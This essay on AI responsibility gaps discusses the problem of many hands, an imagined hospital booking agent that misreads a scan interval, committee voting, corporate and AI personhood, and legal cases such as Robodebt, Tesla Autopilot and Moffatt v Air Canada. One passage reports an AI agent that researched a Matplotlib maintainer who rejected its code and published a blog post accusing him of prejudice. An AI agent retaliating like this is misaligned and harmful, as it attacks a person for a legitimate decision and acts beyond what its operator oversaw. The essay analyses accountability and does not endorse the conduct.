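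On METR's evidence, it would be hard to show that Anthropic was reckless about catastrophe when it used or released its July 2026 models, since even a critical reviewer thought the risk was low. That defence may not last. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. If the risk is low mainly because the models can't yet do much, each more capable model needs a new assessment. A company that relied on the old assessment would repeat the mistake of a hospital that lets its system keep learning and never tests it again.

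## Do the shares of many people, or of a company, add up to full responsibility?

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote that so many officials contribute to a government's policies, and in such different ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. He called this the problem of many hands. He rejected both blaming whoever is at the top and blaming all the officials as a body. He argued instead for judging each official's responsibility by what that person did and could have done.

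Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. She counted it as one of four barriers to holding people accountable when computers cause harm. The second is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, which makes a faulty program seem like nobody's fault. The third is blaming the computer itself, as when a clerk says that "the system" lost your booking. The fourth is that software companies claim ownership of their programs while their licences disclaim liability for what the programs do.

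One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its software had errors, but the manufacturer had also left out the hardware safety locks of its earlier models, tested the machine poorly and at first dismissed reports from hospitals. Several people at the manufacturer were probably at fault, even though Nissenbaum's barriers can make it hard to hold anyone to account for a disaster like this.

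### Six hands behind one appointment

When an AI agent is used, more people contribute to the outcome. Imagine a hospital uses an agent, built on a language model, to book follow-up scans. In January, a radiologist sees a small shadow on a man's lung and writes "CT 3/12", British medical shorthand for a CT scan in three months. The agent reads it as a date and books the scan for 3 December, by which time the man has advanced cancer.

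At least six parties contributed to this booking:

- The data suppliers provided text in which the shorthand was rare and dates were common.
- The developer trained the model on that text, knowing that its models sometimes guess at an ambiguous abbreviation when they should ask.
- A software firm fine-tuned the model, which means training it further for a particular job. It used letters from a hospital that writes "three months" in full.
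- The man's hospital, the deployer, connected the agent to its booking system after a short trial.
- The radiologist, who was the agent's user, wrote a note that any colleague would have understood.
- A clerk oversees the agent by approving about 400 bookings a day, which leaves her roughly a minute for each. She approved this one.

If any of the six had acted differently, the man might have had his scan in April, but most of them did nothing that would normally count as wrong. *Through the looking glass*, an article about false answers from language models in medicine, says that developers have a duty to test their models and disclose their limits, and that the institutions deploying them have a duty to check that they work in the local setting. By that standard, the hospital is most at fault, because an afternoon spent reviewing its own radiologists' reports would have exposed the problem.

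So there may be no responsibility gap here, although the family would need records from several organisations to find out. Finding out would be even harder if one agent had read the report and another had chosen the date.

Overseers are in an awkward position because they are the last people who could have stopped the error. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He defers to the system and orders no biopsy, and the patient dies. Without the system, he would have recommended a biopsy.

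It seems wrong to put the whole burden on a man who had good reason to trust the machine. Lang and colleagues oppose views that do this, and they mention Ezio Di Nucci's proposal to trace responsibility to whoever chose to delegate the task. They think such cases leave a gap, and that clinicians, hospitals, programmers and the programmers' companies should each volunteer to take some responsibility for what is not strictly their fault. Kiener would say that all of them already have to answer for it. Even if all four take some responsibility, the patient's family may wonder whether the shares add up to full responsibility.

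### Whether responsibility is a fixed sum

People often talk as if every bad outcome came with a fixed amount of responsibility, so that each additional person involved leaves less for the others. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman calls this the "pie fallacy".

A person's responsibility doesn't always shrink when others share in the act. If two people push a car over a cliff with the driver asleep inside, each is fully to blame for the driver's death, even if neither could have moved the car alone. If the police later find that a third person helped to push, the first two don't become any less guilty.

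How responsible someone is depends on what she did, what she knew and what she could have done instead. Other people's conduct matters only when it changes one of these things. If the hospital had told the clerk that two teams had already checked how the agent reads dates, she would have had less reason to check for herself, and that would be a real excuse. The involvement of five other parties does not excuse her by itself.

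Compensation does work like a pie. A family's financial losses come to a fixed sum, so if the hospital pays half, the software firm owes at most the other half. When juries give each defendant a percentage of the fault, they are mostly deciding how much each should pay, and it would be a mistake to read those percentages as a measure of how much blame each deserves.

A developer with a thousand engineers therefore can't argue that each bears only a thousandth of the responsibility. This supports people who deny that AI creates gaps. But if blame isn't divided among the people who share it, it probably can't be added up across them either. Suppose that each of the six parties made one small slip and deserves a mild reproach. Six mild reproaches don't add up to the condemnation due to one person who knowingly let a patient die. Da Silva describes gaps as cases in which individual shares add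 up to too little, but it might be more accurate to say that the shares can't be added at all.

This could still be a gap on Köhler, Roughley and Sauer's definition. Someone who denies the gap can reply that several small faults call for several small amounts of blame, and that this seems too little only because we are imagining a single culprit. A plane that crashes after a long chain of minor mistakes raises the same question.

 

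Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap people attribute to AI is reducible to either the problem of many hands or the agency of groups. If that is right, and many small faults can add up to less than full responsibility, it matters a great deal whether a group can be responsible for something its members are not.

### A decision that every member opposed

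A group can do something that none of its members wanted, even when they all vote honestly. Lawyers first noticed this in courts with several judges, and the philosopher Philip Pettit based an argument about responsibility on this.

Suppose the hospital asks a committee of three whether the booking agent may work without a clerk. The agent should do so only if it is accurate enough, the hospital would notice its errors in time, and the clerk is needed more elsewhere. Under the committee's rules, the members vote on each condition separately, and the clerk moves to other work if all three pass.

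| | Accurate enough? | Errors noticed in time? | Clerk needed elsewhere? | Remove the clerk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Manager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Committee | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, under the rule |

Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the hospital removes the clerk. But each member thinks one of the conditions fails, so each would have kept her.

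The committee could have voted on the final question instead, and the clerk would have stayed. But the committee would then have found that the agent met every condition and still refused to let it work alone, so it could not have given the staff a consistent reason. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) cites formal results by List and Pettit showing that a group can't generally stay consistent if it settles each issue only by combining its members' opinions on that issue.

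A few months later, the agent books a scan far too late, nobody notices, and a patient dies. Lazar's audit trail would lead the family to this committee, but all three members could truthfully say they had been against the idea.

That defence is incomplete, because every yes vote in the table was decisive. If the doctor had voted no on accuracy or on noticing errors, the clerk would have stayed. She might answer that she did not know how the others would vote, and that she would have had to misstate her opinion to get the right result. This is a fair answer if the members filled in a form and never met. If they met and saw the votes, any of them could have pointed out that they all opposed the result. If they noticed this and went ahead anyway, several of them would be to blame.

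### How often nobody is responsible

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees use the term "responsibility void" for cases where people's choices together produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), they argue that both Thompson and Pettit were too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short.

In their theory, a person is responsible for an outcome if she acted as an agent, her action contributed to the outcome, and she had a chance to do something less likely to contribute to it. If a committee votes unanimously to remove the clerk when two votes would have been enough, each member can say that the proposal would have passed without her. If only decisive votes counted as contributions, nobody would have contributed, and there would be a responsibility void.

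Braham and van Hees avoid this with a test from legal philosophy. An action contributes to an outcome if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce it. The doctor's and engineer's votes were enough to pass the proposal together, but neither was enough alone, so each was a necessary part of that pair. The same is true of the third member's vote when paired with either of the others. All three members therefore contributed to the outcome, which removes the apparent void.

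In 2011, Braham and van Hees argued that committees can still produce genuine voids, but only under restrictive conditions. The committee in the table may not meet them, because all three members contributed and each could have voted no on everything. Whether there is a void therefore depends on whether members can reasonably be expected to vote against their honest opinions to prevent a bad result. That may be unreasonable if the result is a scheduling error, but if patients may die, a member who foresees the problem should at least object.

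A committee can also split up responsibility. The doctor and the engineer are responsible for the finding that the agent was accurate enough, the doctor and the manager for the one about noticing errors, and the engineer and the manager for the one about the clerk. Perhaps nobody is responsible for the decision as a whole. Braham and van Hees (2017), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, call this fragmentation. They prove that, in a large class of situations, a procedure that gives no single member the power to dictate the outcome can rule out voids only if it allows fragmentation.

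A hospital that wants one person to be responsible for the whole decision can let the head of radiology decide alone, but it then loses the protection of colleagues who can outvote her. Braham and van Hees also point out that who is responsible can depend on the voting rule, because different rules combine people's choices in different ways. Whoever writes a committee's rules therefore helps determine who is responsible for its decisions, and may share responsibility for a bad decision.

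### Letting the company bear the rest

Pettit argued in 2007 that the company itself must bear the responsibility that its members do not. He first tries to show that companies are fit to be held responsible, and then that we should therefore hold them responsible.

On List's account, something is fit to be held responsible if it meets the knowledge and control conditions and can also judge whether its options are right or wrong and act on those judgements. A well-organised company can meet these conditions. It has compliance officers and perhaps an ethics committee, and outsiders can challenge its conduct and get reasons in reply. Pettit calls such an organisation "conversable". List stresses that wanting someone to blame is not enough to make something responsible, since nobody thinks a hurricane is responsible just because it did a lot of damage and no person is at fault.

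Pettit supports the second step mainly with the ferry disaster of 1987, for which no individual seemed guilty enough. If we blame only individuals, people can run an organisation so that each person's fault is always small. List and Pettit add that groups that expect to be held responsible have a reason to develop the procedures that make them fit for responsibility.

The argument is most convincing when information is scattered. Suppose a secretary at the hospital knows that its radiologists write "3/12" to mean three months, and a technician knows that the agent reads such notes as dates. Neither knows what the other knows or has any reason to ask, so both have an excuse. But the hospital had both facts and failed to put them together, so it seems fair to blame the hospital.

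But the hospital is to blame only if it should have had a way to put them together. If it had a sensible system for reporting problems, and this one slipped through despite everyone's best efforts, it is unclear what the hospital did wrong. Pettit's argument therefore helps with sloppy organisations whose members are each only slightly at fault, but not with the case that worries pessimists most, in which the people and their organisation all took proper care and the machine still did something for which a human would have been to blame.

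List says in *Group Responsibility* (2019) that the responsibility of groups supports holding companies liable in civil and even criminal law. *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* replies to Pettit that even if companies can be morally responsible, we should not hold them responsible, because doing so conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society and achieves nothing useful that we couldn't achieve in other ways. This last claim is plausible for compensation and safety, since a regulator can fine the hospital or withdraw its licence without condemning it, but less plausible for a family that wants somebody to admit wrongdoing.

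Punishing an organisation can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. A large fine on a public hospital may leave it with fewer nurses, while the managers who let problems continue may have already left. A small AI company can close, leaving the family to blame a company that no longer exists.

Blaming companies doesn't get rid of the problem of many hands either. Mihaela Constantinescu and Muel Kaptein argued in 2025 that language models make the problem worse for organisations, and that we have to consider many agents at many levels and how they interact. In the case of the man with the shadow on his lung, the developer, the software firm and the hospital are separate organisations, and each knew something that the others didn't. Blaming organisations narrows thousands of people down to a few organisations, which makes it much easier for the family to know where to start, but it doesn't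 guarantee that any of them was seriously at fault.

### From companies to machines

List extends Pettit's reasoning to AI. He suggests thinking of a company as a kind of AI system that runs on people and procedures instead of electronics. If a company can be responsible even though it isn't human, he sees no reason in principle why a machine could not be. In 2021, he did not think any existing system came close.

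List denies that unpredictability is enough to excuse manufacturers and operators. He says that people can be responsible for what an AI system does if they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it, but he worries that their combined responsibility may be less than we would attribute to a human who did the same thing. He also rewords Himmelreich's definition so that there can be a gap when nobody is *fully* responsible, even if a manager was slightly careless.

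He explains why designers might not be responsible by comparing them to the parents of an adult, who made their child what he is but aren't responsible for his crimes. Goetze also used parents, but of a young child, to argue for nearly the opposite conclusion. The young child seems the better comparison for present systems, because a developer can usually retrain or withdraw its model, and parents have no such power over an adult.

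List acknowledges that the comparison between companies and machines has a weakness, because people make up a company but only design and run a machine. A hospital may be able to respond to moral criticism only because its staff understand it. List replies that it doesn't matter how an organisation responds to reasons, as long as it does, so a machine might do it some other way. That may be true, but a company is still weak evidence that a machine without people inside it could be responsible.

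This issue is less remote than it was in 2021, because language models can now discuss the reasons for and against what they did, often very well. The booking agent might apologise to the patient and promise to be more careful. But if its weights stay fixed and nobody gives it a record of the conversation, it will read the next "3/12" the same way. List's conditions require it to act on its judgements as well as express them.

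List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or human legal representatives take full responsibility for it. Either arrangement may need financial backing or insurance. He wants to stop people from using "the algorithm did it" to escape liability for risky decisions. Where a responsible machine is unrealistic, he suggests strict liability, as in the food industry, which would give owners and operators a reason to make the system safer and to buy insurance.

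Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that requiring moral machines is too onerous, because they are technically difficult to build and there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. He also argues that transferring liability fills a gap only by applying principles of group responsibility that we already have good reason to accept, so AI needs no special rules.

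A representative can agree to pay for any harm the system causes, but agreeing to take the blame doesn't put them at fault, as Kiener argued about officers who accept blame in advance.

### Suing the machine

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies assign to solve practical problems, which avoids the question of what a machine would have to be like to deserve responsibility. We can split the bundle, so an AI system could be subject to legal sanctions without having a vote, or make contracts without being conscious.

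Its model is maritime law. When a ship causes damage, its owner may be in another country or hidden behind shell companies, so the victims can sue the ship itself. A court can seize the ship and sell it to pay them. The paper imagines an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software.

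This is a sensible solution for an agent that has no owner, but a ship is much easier to seize because it is worth a lot of money and can be in only one harbour at a time. An agent's software may be free to download, and copies may be running in several countries. The idea would probably work only if agents had to register and leave a deposit before doing business.

A more serious objection is that companies could use legal personhood to shed blame. In 2024, Abeba Birhane, Jelle van Dijk and Frank Pasquale compared proposed robot rights to the rights of corporations, and warned that robot rights could shield the companies behind today's AI from legal accountability. An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, similarly argues that describing a system's ability to work independently as moral agency gives people a way to deflect responsibility.

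For example, the software firm could register its booking agent as a person and give it £10,000. A family that lost £1 million would sue the agent and recover only £10,000, while the firm kept its profits.

Supporters can reply that a legislature could keep the firm liable as well. That answers the objection but removes much of the reason for making the agent a person, since the family could sue the firm. Personhood is most useful when nobody can find an owner. But if the law makes the agent the only defendant in those cases, companies will have a reason to become hard to find. Any such law would therefore need heavy penalties for releasing an agent anonymously.

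In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr gives a different reason for attributing responsibility to the machine. Someone who makes a promise or states a fact owes something to the listener in particular. Löhr argues that we can't make sense of conversations with chatbots without attributing such commitments to them, and that attributing them to the chatbots' owners instead doesn't work. So either chatbots don't really speak, or we have to broaden our idea of responsibility. Löhr prefers the second option.

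Löhr's argument is hard to accept for a chatbot that speaks on someone's behalf. If the booking agent writes to the patient that his doctor wants to see him in December, the hospital has told him something false, just as if a clerk had typed the letter. The argument is more plausible for a companion chatbot that promises to remember a user's birthday, because the promise doesn't seem to be the company's. But if the chatbot forgets, the user probably gains nothing by holding it responsible.

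### Committees with machines on them

Pettit and List both assume that people's responsibility sometimes falls short, and assign the rest to something else. If they are right, they have closed some gaps, but they have not shown that humans remain fully accountable. Someone who wants to show that has to argue, like Braham and van Hees, that the shortfall is smaller than it seems, or count a company's responsibility as human because people make up the company.

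This responsibility will become harder to count as human as AI systems take over more of the work. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* discusses groups that include both people and AI systems. Suppose the hospital replaces the engineer on its committee with an AI system that votes the same way. The committee reaches the same decision, and if the hospital was responsible before, it presumably still is. But the doctor is now the only human who voted that the agent was accurate enough, and the manager is the only human who voted that the clerk was needed elsewhere.

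If the hospital also replaces the doctor and the manager with AI systems, no human votes on the committee's decisions. The hospital may still have an ethics procedure and give reasons for its decisions, but AI systems now carry out the procedure and write the reasons. Blaming the hospital for what the committee decides then comes very close to blaming a machine. We can still ask the people who handed the committee over to AI systems why they did it, and they are to blame for that choice if they had no good reason. But they may know no more than the patient's family about why the committee voted as it did.

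## Does legal liability settle who is responsible?

Legal liability doesn't seem to settle the dispute about responsibility gaps. When an automated system harms someone, a court can order a company or a government to pay without deciding whether anyone deserves blame. The cases so far suggest that being liable for a harm isn't enough to make someone responsible for it, since the people who pay are often not the people who deserve blame.

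### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only an annual figure, which the system divided evenly between the fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the person had declared, and the person did not show that it was wrong, the system counted the difference as undeclared income and the government demanded benefits back.

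Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and truthfully declared no income for the other half. Averaging spread her income evenly at $1,000 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden $13,000 while she was unemployed.

The government had compared benefit claims with tax records before, but only to decide which files officers should check. They checked about 20,000 a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer. By late 2016 the new system was sending 20,000 letters a week, according to the overview of a royal commission's report, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Trials had already shown that only about 40 percent of people got in touch, so officials could have expected the system to use averaging on most of the others.

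According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It promised to refund the money and paid a further $112 million to settle a class action, without admitting liability. The judge thought the negligence claims were weak and the strongest claims were for unjust enrichment, which means keeping money that one has no right to. A court can order repayment on that ground without finding that anybody was careless.

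He also said that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but there was little evidence they knew the scheme was unlawful. The royal commission, which reported in 2023, had much more evidence. Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law, and a briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet the following month left out averaging and said no legislation was needed. The commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have thought the plan had changed.

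The commission also concluded that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department that designed the scheme, knew the cabinet proposal was misleading and chose to stay silent, as InQueensland (2023) reported. In a chapter sealed until 2026, it referred Campbell, four other officials and Scott Morrison to the country's anti-corruption body. Morrison was the social services minister in early 2015 and later became prime minister.

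The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reached different conclusions about most of them. It found that Mark Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading another department in 2015, and that Serena Wilson had done so by intentionally misleading the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, had not acted corruptly. The Commission did not refer anyone to prosecutors, because key admissions from its investigation could not be used in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak.

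The royal commission's evidence also helped the victims reopen their settlement. In June 2026 the court approved another $475 million in compensation (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*), and the government again admitted no liability. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. Felicity de Somerville, who lost $11,500 from her bank account without warning, told reporters that nobody should be surprised by the lack of consequences for the people involved (Canberra Daily, *Revealed*, 2026).

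Unlike the systems that worried Matthias, Robodebt did not learn. It applied a rule that officials had given it. If the royal commission was right about what the officials knew, several people met both the control and the knowledge conditions. Yet the state paid, using money from taxpayers, including the victims. Some people can therefore be to blame for a harm while others bear nearly all the legal consequences.

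### The safety driver in Tempe

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the car made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone.

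The board also criticised Uber at length. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. It had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one and did little to check that the remaining person was paying attention.

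Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. A prosecutor announced in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez, charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, lost control. Public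 discussion was much more about the pilots' errors than about how automation had left them unprepared.

The idea fits Vasquez only in part. She had a brake pedal and a clear duty to watch the road, and the board thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down, so it seems right that she bore some of the blame. But people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs their help, as was well known before 2018, and Uber chose to rely on one person to do it for hours at a time. The criminal case dealt with her part in the death, but the family settled with Uber, so their claim ended without a trial of the company's part.

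A moral crumple zone is in one way the opposite of a responsibility gap, because somebody gets too much blame instead of nobody getting enough. But a crumple zone can also hide a gap. If the hospital's clerk lost her job for approving the wrong booking, the case might look closed even though the people who gave her 400 bookings a day to check had not been held responsible.

### A jury divides the fault

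The driver and Tesla both bore legal responsibility for a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee mostly at fault but assigned 33 percent of the fault to Tesla. iFeng (2026), a Chinese news site, reports that Tesla's bill of about $243 million consists of roughly $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). If Tesla had accepted, no jury would have decided whether it was at fault.

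After the fatal crash in 2016, Tesla had said that its customer was always in control and responsible. The Miami jury evidently agreed that McGee was responsible, but did not think this cleared the company. The plaintiffs' lawyer told Electrek (2026) that Tesla was liable both for Autopilot's part in the crash and for misrepresenting what Autopilot could do. People decide what marketing claims to make, and they can easily foresee that those claims may lead drivers to trust a system too much. The verdict therefore does not support the idea that AI leaves nobody responsible.

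The amounts are a poor guide to how much blame each party deserves. Tesla's punitive damages are nearly five times its share of the compensation, and they may still be reduced. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence more than supported it. By July the case was before a federal appeal court, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked to throw out the verdict. Three state attorneys general want the court at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If that limit applied to Tesla's own share, the total would fall by some $70 million, to about $172 million, without any new evidence about the crash.

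### A chatbot's promise

Air Canada tried a different defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's website chatbot told him he could buy a ticket straight away and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline did not give that discount after the purchase, and the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct rule.

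Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

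The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. That ground is narrower than the principle people often cite the decision for, that companies answer for whatever their AI says. Anyone could have found the mistake by asking the chatbot about bereavement fares and comparing its answer with the airline's own page. The tribunal didn't have to decide whether a company would be liable if it had tested its chatbot thoroughly and still failed to prevent a bizarre answer. Its decisions also don't bind courts.

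### An agent whose owner stayed anonymous

It is harder to sue over an AI system's actions when the person running it is anonymous than when a company's name is on the website. In early 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used programming library Matplotlib, rejected code submitted by an AI agent. The agent then researched him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The person who ran the agent later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said it had acted on its own, with little oversight.

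In the Undark opinion piece *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, the neurointensive-care doctor Adam Schiavi warns that such stories invite "responsibility laundering", in which people excuse themselves by saying that the agent did it. He therefore opposes legal personhood for agents. He proposes that every agent have a publicly named person who authorised what it may do, can switch it off, and remains answerable even when it exceeds its permissions.

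The owner's excuse is weak. Someone who lets an agent publish on the internet and then hardly looks at what it does has made a careless choice, and by the reasoning of Köhler and Königs is at least partly to blame for the result. Shambaugh didn't know whom to blame or sue, and a register of agents would help with that problem. But Schiavi's named person could become another moral crumple zone if a company gave the role to a junior employee with no real power over the agent.

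### An output nobody could foresee

Most of these harms were fairly easy to foresee. Outputs that careful people did not expect are a harder legal problem, and in those cases the result depends on which kind of liability applies.

Suppose a hospital uses a sorting system that misses 100 cancers a year, where its doctors would have missed 300. Any doctor would have caught 20 of the cancers it missed, and one of those 20 patients dies. The head of radiology had tested the system properly and had no better option.

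Under *fault liability*, the family has to show that somebody's failure to take reasonable care caused the death. Courts usually also require that a reasonable person could have foreseen that general type of harm, though not exactly how it came about. If everyone was careful, the family gets nothing. Legal fault is close to ordinary moral blame but not identical to it. English courts, for example, hold a learner driver to the standard of a competent driver, so a learner who does her best can still be negligent in law. What counts as reasonable care is less settled for AI than for driving. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer et al., 2024) lists the role of industry standards in judging negligence among the questions that AI agents will make contentious.

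*Vicarious liability* makes one party pay for another's wrong. The usual example is an employer, who is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even after careful hiring and supervision. If a radiologist at the hospital had carelessly overlooked the tumour, the family could have claimed against the hospital. Software has no legal duties, so it can't commit a wrong for which the hospital would be liable. Patients may therefore have lost a claim when the hospital replaced the radiologist with a machine, even though the machine misses fewer cancers.

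Legislators could restore the claim by treating the system's errors as if an employee had made them. A court would then ask whether a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour. The hospital would pay for missing the 20 obvious tumours but not the 80 faint ones. Himmelreich's definition of a gap also compares the system with a human, so this rule would compensate people in nearly the same cases where he would look for a gap. The rule would be harder to apply to an AI agent that does something no employee would think of doing, or does ten thousand things in the time an employee needs for one.

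Under *strict liability*, people in many countries who keep tigers or set off explosives have to pay for any harm that results, however careful they were. Strict liability for products is narrower, because the victim still has to show that the product was defective, which usually requires showing that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A system that cuts missed cancers from 300 to 100 may well meet that standard even though it overlooked a tumour that any doctor would have seen. The developer's lawyers would argue much as Simpson and Müller do about tolerable failures. Strict liability, which List recommends when nobody can build a responsible machine, therefore guarantees payment only if the law applies it to harm and not just to defects.

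### What the new statutes change

The European Union's revised product liability rules, Directive 2024/2853, explicitly count software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after its release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that this behaviour causes.

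This comes close to answering Matthias, at least in law. If Sony sold a robot dog under these rules and it learned to gallop and injured a child, Sony could not escape liability merely because nobody had programmed it to gallop. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not money lost by missing a meeting, so the executive stranded on the 34th floor could not use it to claim for that loss.

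A manufacturer can also still avoid liability for an unforeseeable defect by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover it. The test is what the science of the day could have revealed, so a company can't rely on having failed to look. Member states may abolish this defence, but where they keep it, a developer could use it for a failure that nobody had imagined.

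The directive also helps victims who can't find out what went wrong. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, and the victim shows that a defect was likely, the court can presume that there was one. It can similarly presume that the defect caused the harm. The family of the patient with the missed tumour might therefore win even if nobody could explain why the system cleared the scan. That would be fair to the family, but they still wouldn't know who, if anyone, had been at fault.

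The directive mainly concerns manufacturers, so a claim against the hospital would usually depend on national law. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue those who use AI carelessly. Once a victim had shown that the defendant was at fault, courts could sometimes have presumed that the fault caused the system's output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it thought member states and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree on it.

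The EU's AI Act instead sets duties that apply before anyone gets hurt. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, overrule it and stop it. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Such a rule in Tempe would have directed attention to whether Uber had given Vasquez a task that a person could do. The EU has delayed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare benefits, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

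California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the argument that the British Columbia tribunal thought Air Canada was making. It would also prevent a defendant from arguing that the AI system that attacked Shambaugh had acted on its own.

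Under the statute, defendants may still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how far other people were at fault. The statute is therefore consistent with Köhler's view that a machine's agency does not excuse the people who use it. It also leaves room for Matthias's point about prediction, because a developer who took every reasonable precaution could still persuade a jury that the harm was unforeseeable.

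### Filling a gap or paying for it

Suppose a legislature went further and made the developer pay for every obvious tumour the system missed, whether or not anyone could have prevented the error. Nobody at the developer was careless, but the family receives a large sum. Is anyone now responsible for the death who was not responsible before?

Da Silva distinguishes two ways of filling a responsibility gap. Filling it theoretically means finding someone who really is responsible, perhaps by revising our theory of responsibility or recognising a new kind of agent. Filling it practically means having somebody do what a responsible person would have had to do, such as pay compensation or apologise. He argues that filling a gap practically can leave the gap in moral responsibility open. The law can treat the developer as responsible for the death without making it morally responsible.

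In the Robodebt case, the government refunded the debts and paid hundreds of millions of dollars more, but this did not settle whether the officials who misled others were to blame. If paying for a harm cannot remove deserved blame, it is hard to see how it could create blame where nobody deserves any. Liability does sometimes follow blame, as it did when the Miami jury punished Tesla. But in such cases the court has identified someone who was already at fault, so there was no responsibility gap for the damages to fill.

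In 2022, Daniela Glavaničová and Matteo Pascucci defended vicarious liability as a response to responsibility gaps. According to Da Silva's summary, they begin with the purposes of holding people responsible, which include blaming and punishing wrongdoers, making people account for what happened, preventing further harm and compensating victims. They think the law can best achieve these purposes by imposing vicarious liability on people who had some, but not complete, control over the outcome.

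Their approach has the advantage of focusing on what victims lack. If a patient needs money for treatment after a late diagnosis, a payment meets that need, and she may not care whether philosophers would call the gap filled. Liability can also make a developer test its system more carefully, and a lawsuit can force it to disclose records it would never have shared voluntarily. For people who want compensation, prevention or information, the practical solution may be enough.

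Legal liability does much less for people who want somebody to blame. The law can require a company to pay even when the company is not to blame. Apologies have a similar limit. Da Silva doubts that a new chief executive can genuinely apologise for something that happened before she arrived, although she can announce that the company is sorry.

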